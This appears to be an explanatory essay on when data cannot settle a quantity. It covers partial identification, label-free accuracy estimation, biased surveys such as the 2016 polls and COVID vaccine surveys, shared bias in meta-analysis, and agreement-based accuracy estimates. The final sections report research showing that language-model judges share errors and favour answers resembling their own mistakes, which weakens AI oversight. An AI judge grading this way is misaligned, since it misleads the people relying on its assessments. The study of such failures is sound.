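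The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. In one of Manski's examples, the survival rate of patients lies between 0.4 and 0.7 for one clinician, between 0.2 and 0.6 for a second and between 0.5 and 1 for a third. If we assume that all three have the same survival rate, that rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. If two of the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption would have been false. But the overlap doesn't show that the assumption is true. Survival rates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 would fit the same data, and with equal numbers of patients the average would then be 0.37, well below 0.5.

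A statistician can also narrow the range with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values, chosen before seeing the data. Suppose one statistician expects the Emperor to be about 170 cm tall, give or take 7 cm, and expects the folklore's error to be about zero, give or take 5 cm. The survey then fixes the sum of the two at 180 cm. If both distributions are normal, the statistician should now estimate the height at 176.6 cm, give or take 4.1 cm. A colleague who makes the same assumptions, except that she expects the folklore to overstate the height by about 5 cm, will arrive at 173.3 cm with the same spread. Another billion guesses won't reduce the spread or bring the two estimates closer. If the target were identifiable, enough data would normally settle such a disagreement. Here the 3.3 cm difference comes entirely from the statisticians' prior beliefs about the folklore,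 and the guesses are no evidence for either view.

Many researchers dislike reporting ranges. The statistician William Cochran helped propose an early version of the approach in 1954, for surveys with missing answers, but by 1977 he thought the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes a better objection. It calls Manski's approach principled but warns that a range on its own can hide what the data show. Two studies of a treatment may give the same range for its average effect even though one found a clear benefit in a particular group of patients and the other found none. The review recommends reporting both the range and the effect in the group. Manski worries that researchers will report only the effect in the group and quietly change the target to something they can estimate exactly. Reporting both seems right, provided nobody presents the group's result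 as the answer for everyone.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without any new labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves when this is possible, and that no method works for every kind of change. With labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one, a researcher can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting if and only if these data, together with the assumptions about what has changed, uniquely determine how likely each answer is for each input there.

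A made-up case shows how much this can matter. In the first hospital, half of the lumps are malignant. A shadow appears on the scan for 90 per cent of the malignant lumps and 30 per cent of the benign ones. The model answers "malignant" whenever there is a shadow and is right 80 per cent of the time. A second hospital has no biopsies, and only 36 per cent of its scans have a shadow, compared with 60 per cent in the first.

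One explanation is covariate shift, in which the share of scans with shadows has changed but the chance of cancer with or without a shadow has not. In the first hospital, 75 per cent of lumps with a shadow were malignant and 87.5 per cent of lumps without one were benign. Shadows appear on 36 per cent of scans in the second hospital, so the model's accuracy there would be 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83 per cent. The other explanation is label shift, in which cancer is rarer in the second hospital but malignant and benign lumps look as they did before. If 10 per cent of the lumps there are malignant, shadows would still appear on 36 per cent of scans, but the model's accuracy would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72 per cent.

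The second hospital therefore can't tell from its scans whether the model has got better or worse. An estimator that assumes covariate shift will give 83 per cent, one that assumes label shift will give 72, and the two figures will look equally precise. Outside evidence, such as regional cancer statistics, might help the hospital choose between them. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) notes that one earlier method assumed covariate shift, another required the proportions of the labels in advance, and a third needed the features to be independent of one another given the label. Its own method allows the labels and a few features to change together. Anyone choosing among these methods should first consider which assumption is true of their data, because accuracy on other people's benchmarks won't settle that.

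### A proof that covers every label-free method

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, uses two worlds to prove a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if it is right about 90 per cent of the answers to which it attaches 90 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Its calibration error is the average distance between its confidence and how often it is right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang's theorem is that any estimator of this error that uses no true labels will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 0.5. (This assumes that the distance may vary fairly freely with the level of confidence. A tighter limit on that variation gives a lower figure.)

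The proof compares a world where the model is perfectly calibrated with one where its accuracy exceeds its confidence by 1 at every confidence level. The model's outputs are the same in both, so a label-free estimator gives the same answer. As written, the second world is impossible, because a model with 90 per cent confidence would have to be right 190 per cent of the time. The argument works if accuracy is below confidence instead. Suppose a model attaches 90 per cent confidence to every answer, and is right 90 per cent of the time in one world and never right in the other. The calibration errors are 0 and 0.9, so every label-free estimator is off by at least 0.45 in one of the worlds.

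The repaired theorem is correct, but it depends on a world in which a model with 90 per cent confidence is always wrong. If we assume that accuracy is between 80 and 90 per cent, the lower bound is 0.05, and Wang has a corollary along these lines. The theorem is therefore a worst-case result. It shows that label-free methods can't come with a guarantee without assumptions, which is important, but it doesn't show that their estimates are usually bad. The abstract's claim that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration" is too strong.

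Wang's own experiments are a reason to doubt that reading. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, three models tended to be right more often when their confidence was higher, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Someone who had checked this relationship on labelled questions could use it to estimate accuracy on similar unlabelled ones, and would probably do much better than the worst case, assuming the relationship held for the new questions too.

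Wang also reports that confidence did not predict the size of the calibration gap. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant (80 per cent according to the abstract, 89 per cent according to the body of the paper). This evidence is weak, although the theorem does not depend on it. Wang computed the correlations across groups of answers with similar confidence, and there were often very few groups. Several results are a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what one gets from three points. Wang replies that the same data were enough to detect the link between confidence and accuracy, but a strong relationship can show up in a sample too small to reveal a weaker one.

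Another of Wang's corollaries extends the bound to any AI judge that sees only the questions and answers, however capable the judge is. This is fair as a worst case for the scans, but it doesn't hold if each of the 1,000 questions asks for the product of two numbers. A judge that does the multiplication will find the model's accuracy exactly, without any labels. The proof fails here because the two worlds can't both exist. If the model answered that 83 times 97 is 8,051, that answer is right in every possible world.

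### Missing information and missing computation

In mathematics the question usually determines the answer already. Nobody has to observe anything to find the two prime factors of 8,051, though it may take a while to find them by hand. The two-worlds test gives the right result, that the target is recoverable, but someone who has not done the work still doesn't know the answer. What they lack is computation. (There are exceptions. Mathematicians have shown that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, by describing one mathematical world where it holds and another where it fails, both of which satisfy the axioms.)

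Mutual information doesn't capture this difference because its definition puts no limit on computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because they reveal those plans in principle, but they are useless to a reader who can't decode them.

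Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family *V* of prediction methods that the reasoner can actually use. A method assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right one. The lowest average loss that any method in *V* can achieve takes the place of entropy. Usable information is the reduction in this loss when the method gets to see the data:

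I_V(*D* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T* | *D*)

If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* is restricted, processing the input can increase usable information. Suppose someone receives large products of two primes and must say whether the smaller prime of each ends in 1 or 3, and the answer is yes half the time. The product determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after factoring. The usable information is close to zero for someone who can't factor the numbers, but it rises to 1 bit once a computer has found the factors. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same measure, along with a version for single items that is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

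The data processing inequality still sets an upper limit on usable information, although Xu and colleagues describe this result as a violation of it. A reasoner restricted to certain methods can't predict better than one who may use any method. As long as the permitted methods include guessing at the correct base rate, here fifty-fifty, usable information never exceeds mutual information. Computation can raise usable information from zero to 1 bit for the prime numbers, but never above 0.278 bits for the sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time.

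Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss cases where people apply the inequality too broadly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with only the rules of chess and became better than any human by playing against itself. In Shannon's sense it gained no information, since the rules already determine which positions are won. Yet it plainly learned a lot. Similar reasoning would imply that mathematicians learn nothing when they derive theorems from axioms. (Self-training in mathematics, where a model learns from answers that it produced and selected itself, can benefit from the same fact.)

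Their alternative starts with all the programs that can model the data within a fixed amount of computing time. From these, they choose the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average length of the data after it compresses them. They call the program's length epiplexity, and it measures the structure that a reasoner with limited time can learn. The average length of the compressed data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that reasoner.

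In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated every row 48 times by a fixed rule that looked only at a cell and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row completely determines the final one, so no information was missing. The models soon learned to predict the result of one rule, made no progress on a second, and kept improving slowly on a third. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. So a given learner may not find an answer even when the data determine it, and extra computation doesn't always create something worth learning. Epiplexity also measures structure in general, and Finzi and colleagues are clear that it does not show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. For example, a model could learn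 a great deal about the folklore of emperors without learning a particular emperor's height.

When several answers seem possible, someone who can't do the calculation may not be able to tell whether the information in the question determines the answer. If it does, more computing time, a better algorithm or a checker for proposed answers may be worth paying for. If it doesn't, the money is better spent on a new source of data, such as a biopsy, whose results would differ depending on which answer is true. A person's values may be impossible to recover from behaviour alone, because different aims combined with different mistakes can produce the same behaviour.

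Many practical questions have one part that the available information settles and another that it does not. A program's code determines whether it correctly sorts every list of up to a million numbers, even if nobody can check every list, but not whether it uses the order the customer wanted. If the request was only to "sort the results", two customers could have written the same words and wanted opposite orders, so someone has to ask the customer because no amount of computing will reveal which order was meant.

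## Estimating the error that more data will leave

The 5 cm error in the story about the Emperor was made up, but in practice someone has to estimate the error. When the target is an average over a known population, such as the share of adults who are vaccinated or the share of patients whom a model classified correctly, a short identity shows what the error depends on.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it as follows. Give each member of the population a value *G*, and let *R* be 1 if the dataset includes that member and 0 if it doesn't. Write *f* for the share of the population that the dataset includes. The sample mean is then the population average of *R* × *G*, divided by *f*, so

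sample mean − population mean = (average of *RG* − *f* × average of *G*) / *f*

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. *G* has standard deviation σ. *R* is 1 for a share *f* of the population and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

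Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive when members with high values were more likely to get into the dataset. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded values are correct.

The hospital had biopsy results for 400 of its 1,000 patients, and its model was right for 90 per cent of them. If the model was right for only 75 per cent of the others, its true accuracy is 81 per cent, and the estimate from the biopsied patients is 9 points too high. Here σ is 0.392, √(0.6/0.4) is 1.22 and ρ is 0.187. Their product is 0.09.

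### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same error as the data in hand. A random sample of *m* people has a mean squared error of about σ²/*m*, if *m* is small compared with the population. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error makes σ² cancel, and

effective sample size ≈ (*f*/(1 − *f*)) / ρ²

For the hospital, this is 0.667/0.035, or about 19, so its 400 biopsies estimate the model's overall accuracy about as well as 19 biopsies of randomly chosen patients would.

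In a large population, a much smaller correlation does more damage. With *f* at 1 per cent and ρ at 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400. The number of responses doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same for 2.3 million responses from the American electorate as for 10 million from a country of a billion people. A correlation of 0.005 would be invisible on a scatter plot, but it is a hundred times larger than the correlation of about 0.00005 that chance alone would typically produce in a random sample from the American electorate.

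Raising *f* does not always reduce the error. If reminders make everyone twice as likely to answer a survey, the mix of respondents stays the same and so does the error. Since *f* has doubled, ρ must have risen by a factor of about √2. To avoid this problem, the formula can be written in terms of the error *b* as σ²/*b*², which contains neither *f* nor ρ. For the Emperor, it gives 10,000/25, so the billion guesses are worth 400 guesses from people who share no folklore.

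### The 2016 election

Meng based his choice of 0.005 on the 2016 US presidential election. He used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, and compared the answers of 35,829 people who had verifiably voted with the results in each state. The correlations were scattered around zero for Clinton's supporters, but for Trump's they were almost all negative and centred near −0.005.

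He then guessed very roughly that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign had reached 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If half the electorate supports a candidate, a correlation of −0.005 means that 0.95 per cent of his supporters respond and 1.05 per cent of everyone else. The pooled polls would put him at 47.5 per cent instead of 50. The usual margin of error for the pooled polls would be less than 0.07 points, compared with 5 points for a random sample of 400.

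The figure of 400 assumes that ρ would be the same in a much larger collection of polls as in one survey. The election study had reached under 0.03 per cent of voters, and at a fixed ρ the error in a sample that small is about six times the error in a 1 per cent sample. If the error had stayed the same instead of ρ, the pooled polls would have been only as accurate as a random sample of far fewer than 400 people. However, Meng deliberately used raw data, whereas pollsters weight their samples to correct some of the imbalance. The calculation is best read as an illustration of how a small bias can make a large sample much less accurate.

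More data also makes the stated interval worse. Suppose the bias is 2.5 points and the analyst reports the estimate plus or minus two standard errors:

| Responses | Standard error (points) | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 93% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In the 2016 data, the usual 95 per cent intervals for Trump's share contained the actual result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, and they tended to miss by more standard errors in states with more voters.

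A large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey when it covers most of the population. Meng compares official records on 80 per cent of a population with a 1 per cent survey that 60 per cent of people answer. The records estimate the population average more accurately unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, the factor drops to about 13.

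### Three surveys of vaccination

Normally nobody can calculate ρ, because it requires data on people with *R* = 0 and everyone in a sample has *R* = 1. American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in early 2021 were an exception, because researchers could compare them with an official figure, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of doses reported by states.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison for three surveys: one by Carnegie Mellon's Delphi Group with Facebook, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, and one by the news site Axios with the polling firm Ipsos. The margins below follow from the sample sizes and the surveys' own allowances for weighting. The last column divides 0.25, the largest possible variance of a yes/no answer, by the squared error.

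| Survey | Responses | 95% margin (points) | Overestimate in mid-May (points) | Effective sample size, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | ±0.2 | 17 | 9 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | ±0.8 | 14 | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | ±3.3 | 4.2 | 142 |

Bradley and colleagues also estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April. The small survey's intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The exception was presumably mid-May, when its error was larger than its margin of error. Much of a small survey's error in any one wave may be chance, so a single wave gives a noisy estimate of its effective size.

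The error was detectable only by comparison with the official count. The two large surveys asked almost the same question and their estimates were within about 3 points of each other, so an analyst without the count could easily have taken the agreement as confirmation. The small survey's estimate differed from both, but standard inverse-variance weighting would have given it about half of one per cent of the weight, leaving the combined estimate nearly 17 points too high.

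The CDC's count had errors too, because states reported some doses late. Bradley and colleagues looked at how much the CDC had revised earlier figures, then recalculated their results assuming the count was off by 5 per cent in either direction. The Facebook survey's error was still between 14 and 20 percentage points, so late reports of that size can't explain it.

The error came partly from who answered. People with no more than a high school education made up 39 per cent of American adults but 21 per cent of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, because the weights ignored education. That omission can't explain all of the error, since the Household Pulse weighted for education and race and was still far off. Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos recruits its panel by post and lends tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its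 March waves using only age and gender, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at about the same time.

A small survey isn't necessarily accurate. Two of three other small and medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that, in India, a survey with about 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 per cent, and one with about 2,700 still had an average error of 14 per cent.

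### What the effective sample size leaves out

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they helped to design and run. They were replying to an earlier draft that had put its effective sample size at 20. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but said its purpose was to spot changes and compare places. By their calculation, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. Their objection is fair, because a dataset's effective sample size depends on the question it is used to answer.

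They also showed that the error can grow while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their example, half the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to answer. That half makes up 80 per cent of respondents, so the survey overstates vaccination by a fifth at every stage of the campaign. When 15 per cent of people are vaccinated, the survey estimate is 18 per cent, and when 60 per cent are, it is 72 per cent. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and ρ grows too. An analyst who measured the error early on and kept subtracting 3 points would still overstate vaccination by 9 points at the end.

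The survey's designers recommended concentrating on changes over time, since the errors would probably stay constant over short periods and cancel. In this example they don't cancel, and the survey overstates the increase by a fifth as well. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did overstate how fast vaccination was rising. The survey would still show a sudden jump or large differences between states.

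Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the calculated ρ mixes different kinds of error. Suppose half of a population is vaccinated, and an intimidating interviewer visits a random sample and gets everyone in it to claim to be vaccinated. The error is 50 points, and the identity would give a large ρ even though the selection was fair. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the size of the error, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to reduce it, because recruiting a better sample would not help.

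### Pooling studies that share a bias

The Emperor problem also arises when researchers combine many studies of the same question. The usual meta-analysis weights each study by the inverse of its variance and treats the studies' errors as independent. The random-effects method of DerSimonian and Laird is a common refinement that gives each study its own deviation from the average. But it treats those deviations as independent too, so their effect on the estimated average shrinks as studies are added.

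The blog post *Do small studies add up?* proposes adding a term for the bias that a whole literature shares. Its example compares a survey of 100 million Americans about Albert Einstein's height with the heights recorded on an immigration form and a passport. Allowing for a shared bias widens the survey's uncertainty from a thousandth of an inch to about 2 inches, so the final estimate depends mainly on the documents.

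This is the same model as for the Emperor's guesses, with β as the bias that every study shares. If β has standard deviation τ and each study has standard error *s*, the average of *k* studies has variance τ² + *s*²/*k*. Suppose several small studies, each with a standard error of 0.10, find an average effect of 0.30, and one careful trial, with a standard error of 0.05, finds an effect of 0.05. Assume also that τ is 0.10 and that the trial doesn't share the bias.

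| Small studies | Their weight, no shared bias | Combined effect | Their weight, shared bias | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.10 | 11% | 0.08 |
| 25 | 86% | 0.27 | 19% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.30 | 20% | 0.10 |

The shared term limits the combined weight of the small studies to 20 per cent, however many there are. For 25 studies, it also changes the 95 per cent interval from 0.23–0.30 to 0.01–0.19.

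We can't estimate τ from the small studies alone, but the trial gives some indication of its size. If 25 small studies shared no bias, the gap of 0.25 between their average and the trial would be more than four and a half standard deviations, so that assumption is hard to believe. With τ at 0.10, the gap is a little over two standard deviations, which suggests that 0.10 may be too low. A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for β. A comment under the post notes that if a large study might be fabricated, the sensible answer has two peaks, one for the case where the study is genuine and one for the case where it isn't.

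### Asking the same person again

A person's second guess repeats much of the error in the first. In *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, Scott Alexander reports a survey in which about 6,900 readers of his blog estimated a distance, then guessed again later in the same survey. The true distance was 2,486 km. The typical error was 918 km on the first guess and 967 km on the second. Averaging each person's two guesses reduced the error to 916 km, 2 km less than the first guess alone, while averaging guesses from two different people reduced it to 714 km.

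The 2 km figure is tentative, since it comes from a single question and depends on the method. The geometric mean of the two guesses had an error of 940 km, worse than the first guess alone. After he removed absurd answers, the ordinary average reduced the error from 858 to 845 km. No version reduced the error nearly as much as asking a second person does.

Alexander also describes a much larger study by Van Dolder and Van den Assem, who used several years of data from a Dutch casino's contest in which people guessed the number of objects in a glass container. They estimated that endless guesses from one person would be about as good as single guesses from two people. This would be expected if about half of a person's squared error is a fixed personal error and the other half varies from guess to guess. Waiting longer between guesses increased the gain from guessing again, presumably because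 people had forgotten their first answer.

### When there is no benchmark

Most estimates have no equivalent of the CDC's count. Without one, the analyst has to choose a defensible range for the shared error, widen the interval by that range, and report the random and shared errors separately.

A record of past errors is the best source for the range. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59. The errors ran from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 too high, with a median size of 9.8. Suppose a similar survey of 100,000 people, with no benchmark, finds that 70 per cent are vaccinated. An honest report would give a sampling margin of 0.3 points and add that, judging by earlier surveys, the true figure could be up to 18 points lower or 11 higher. Together these give a range of about 52 to 81 per cent. Readers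 given only the combined range could not tell that a bigger sample would barely narrow it.

When only a range is known for the shared error, its limits should be added to the random margin. For example, a shared error of up to 5 points and a random margin of 3 points give a total margin of 8 points. If there is good evidence for a probability distribution of the shared error, one can add the variances instead, which gives a narrower interval. With standard deviations of 2.5 points for the shared error and 1.5 points for the random error, the 95 per cent margin is a little under 6 points.

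Without a record, one can work from the cause of the error. If vaccinated people are *r* times as likely to answer, the odds of vaccination among respondents are *r* times the true odds. A survey result of 70 per cent corresponds to odds of 2.33. If *r* could be anything from 1 to 2, the true share is between 54 and 70 per cent. People who know the population can argue about whether 2 is plausible more easily than about a correlation of 0.005. The calculation covers only who answers, so false answers need an allowance of their own. (A few true labels can replace much of this guesswork.)

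Records of past errors go out of date, however. The eight German surveys that began between February and June 2021 had a median error of 2.6 points, and seven of them were too low. The later ones were less accurate, and most of the significant errors across all 34 were overestimates. A range based on the first eight would have been too narrow and probably shifted in the wrong direction.

Analysts can also abuse the freedom to choose the range. They can allow 1 point for shared error when they like a result, or allow 20 and declare the study uninformative when they don't. Centring the range on zero can look neutral even when the known errors mostly go one way. Analysts can partly guard against these problems by fixing the range and recording the evidence for it before seeing the estimate, and by using the same range for every study of the same kind, whatever the result.

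It also helps to calculate how large the shared error would have to be to change the decision. If a health department will act only when vaccination is below 60 per cent, the survey result of 70 per cent would lead it to the wrong decision only if vaccinated people were more than 1.56 times as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. The department can publish that threshold without choosing a range for the ratio, and a critic who thinks the true ratio is higher has a specific number to dispute.

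## Using agreement between imperfect sources

When three radiologists read the same scans, a statistician can work out how often each one is right without any biopsies, using only how often they agree with one another. The calculation is correct, and versions of it have been used for decades, but it depends on an assumption about the radiologists' mistakes that their answers can't fully test. It is therefore not an exception to the principle that no processing of the data can reveal a shared error.

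### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose half the lumps are malignant and each judge is as likely to be wrong about a malignant lump as about a benign one. Each pair of judges gets +1 for a scan they agree on and −1 for a scan they disagree on, and their average agreement is the mean of these scores over all the scans. A pair that agrees on 74 per cent of scans has an average agreement of 0.74 − 0.26, or 0.48.

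Now imagine scoring each judge against the truth in the same way, +1 when right and −1 when wrong. Nobody can see these scores, but for a judge with accuracy *p* their average is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Call this number *a*. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one who tosses a coin. With only two possible answers, two judges agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement score on any scan is the product of their two truth scores. If their errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Writing *m₁₂* for the average agreement of judges 1 and 2, and so on, we get

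*m₁₂* = *a₁a₂*, *m₁₃* = *a₁a₃*, *m₂₃* = *a₂a₃*

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

*a₁*² = *m₁₂* × *m₁₃* / *m₂₃*

Suppose the three pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of the scans, so the averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *a₁*² is 0.64 and *a₁* is 0.8, so the first judge is right 90 per cent of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two judges, which correspond to accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent.

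The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Three judges who were right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree just as often as judges who were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, so we have to assume that the judges do better than chance. We also have to assume conditional independence, which means that among items with the same true answer, knowing whether one judge was wrong doesn't help predict whether another was.

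Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a more general method for medical records where the patient's true response is unknown. It allows more than two answers, unequal classes and judges who make one kind of mistake more than another. The data-labelling company Toloka, whose software includes the method, describes two alternating steps. One estimates the probability of each possible answer for each item from the judges' current error rates, and the other re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities. The majority vote is a natural starting point, and the steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. As Kucharski points out, the model still assumes that each item has a single true label.

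Three judges who each choose between two answers can produce eight combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 1, so the data supply seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of lumps that are malignant. The data are therefore just enough to estimate the unknowns, with nothing left over to test the assumptions.

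Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, needed only two tests because they gave both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three free numbers, making six in total. If the tests work equally well in both populations, there are also six unknowns, which are the two disease rates and two error rates for each test. Their example, two skin tests for tuberculosis, shows why conditional independence is a demanding assumption. Both tests detect a reaction to tuberculin, so someone who reacts to it because of an earlier vaccination may well test positive on both.

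### When the judges share a blind spot

Suppose 20 per cent of the scans are misleading and all three judges give the same wrong answer on them. On the remaining scans, each judge is independently right 90 per cent of the time. Each judge's true accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent.

The judges always agree on the misleading scans. On the others, *a* is 0.8 and each pair's average agreement is 0.64. Across all scans, the average is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.712. The formula gives *a* = √0.712 = 0.844, or an accuracy of 92 per cent. The same calculation implies that a majority vote is right 98 per cent of the time, but it is actually right 78 per cent of the time.

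More scans would only make the estimate of 0.712 more precise. Three independent judges who were each right 92.2 per cent of the time would produce every combination of answers exactly as often as these three do. For instance, both groups would be unanimous on 78.4 per cent of scans. By the two-worlds test, the judges' accuracy isn't identifiable unless we assume conditional independence.

A fourth judge with the same blind spot would provide some warning. The four would split evenly on 3.9 per cent of scans, compared with 3.1 per cent for independent judges, and a few thousand scans would be enough to detect the difference. But the statistician still couldn't tell what had caused it. The cause could instead be that 20 per cent of the scans are so easy that every judge gets them right, which would make the judges' accuracy 92 per cent rather than 72. The data would be the same in both cases,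 however many judges there were.

The method does even worse when only some judges share their errors. Suppose two of the three judges are copies of one program, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and the third is an independent radiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time. The copies always agree, and each has an average agreement of 0.48 with the radiologist. The formula gives an accuracy of 100 per cent for the copies and 74 per cent for the radiologist. Anyone who weighted the votes by these estimates would give each copy more weight than the radiologist, who is more accurate.

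### How alike language models' mistakes are

Developers who want to grade AI answers without paying experts often poll several language models and take the majority. Different companies make the models, which might suggest that the models make different errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common, but so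 did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. A model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. When a key is wrong, good models that give the right answer are all marked wrong on the same question, and these cases make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak one's. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the result for weaker models, which make many more real mistakes.

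Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two excellent models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure compares their observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

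Two independent models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would both be right 64 per cent of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3 per cent of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options, not just their final choices. The researchers grouped 130 models by accuracy and found that similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

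Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without a key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent. Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen when one model's answers serve as the key. If the judge and the model it is grading make the same mistake, the judge marks that answer correct.

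### How many votes a panel is worth

Several studies in 2026 measured how much these shared errors reduce the value of a panel. They adapt the idea of effective sample size to votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

As *k* grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, the panel cannot exceed 2.5 effective votes, however many judges of the same kind are added.

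In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models, including three of the strongest then available, which of two responses was better.

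| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last panel resembles the radiologists with the blind spot, whose errors have a correlation of 0.64. Its members were right about 92 per cent of the time. Judges with that accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 would agree so often that the three-judge formula would give each an estimated accuracy of about 97 per cent. That implies an error rate of about 3 per cent, less than half the true rate of about 8 per cent.

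In Kohli's study, the panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of items, barely better than its best member at 71.8 per cent. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the panel was right on about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

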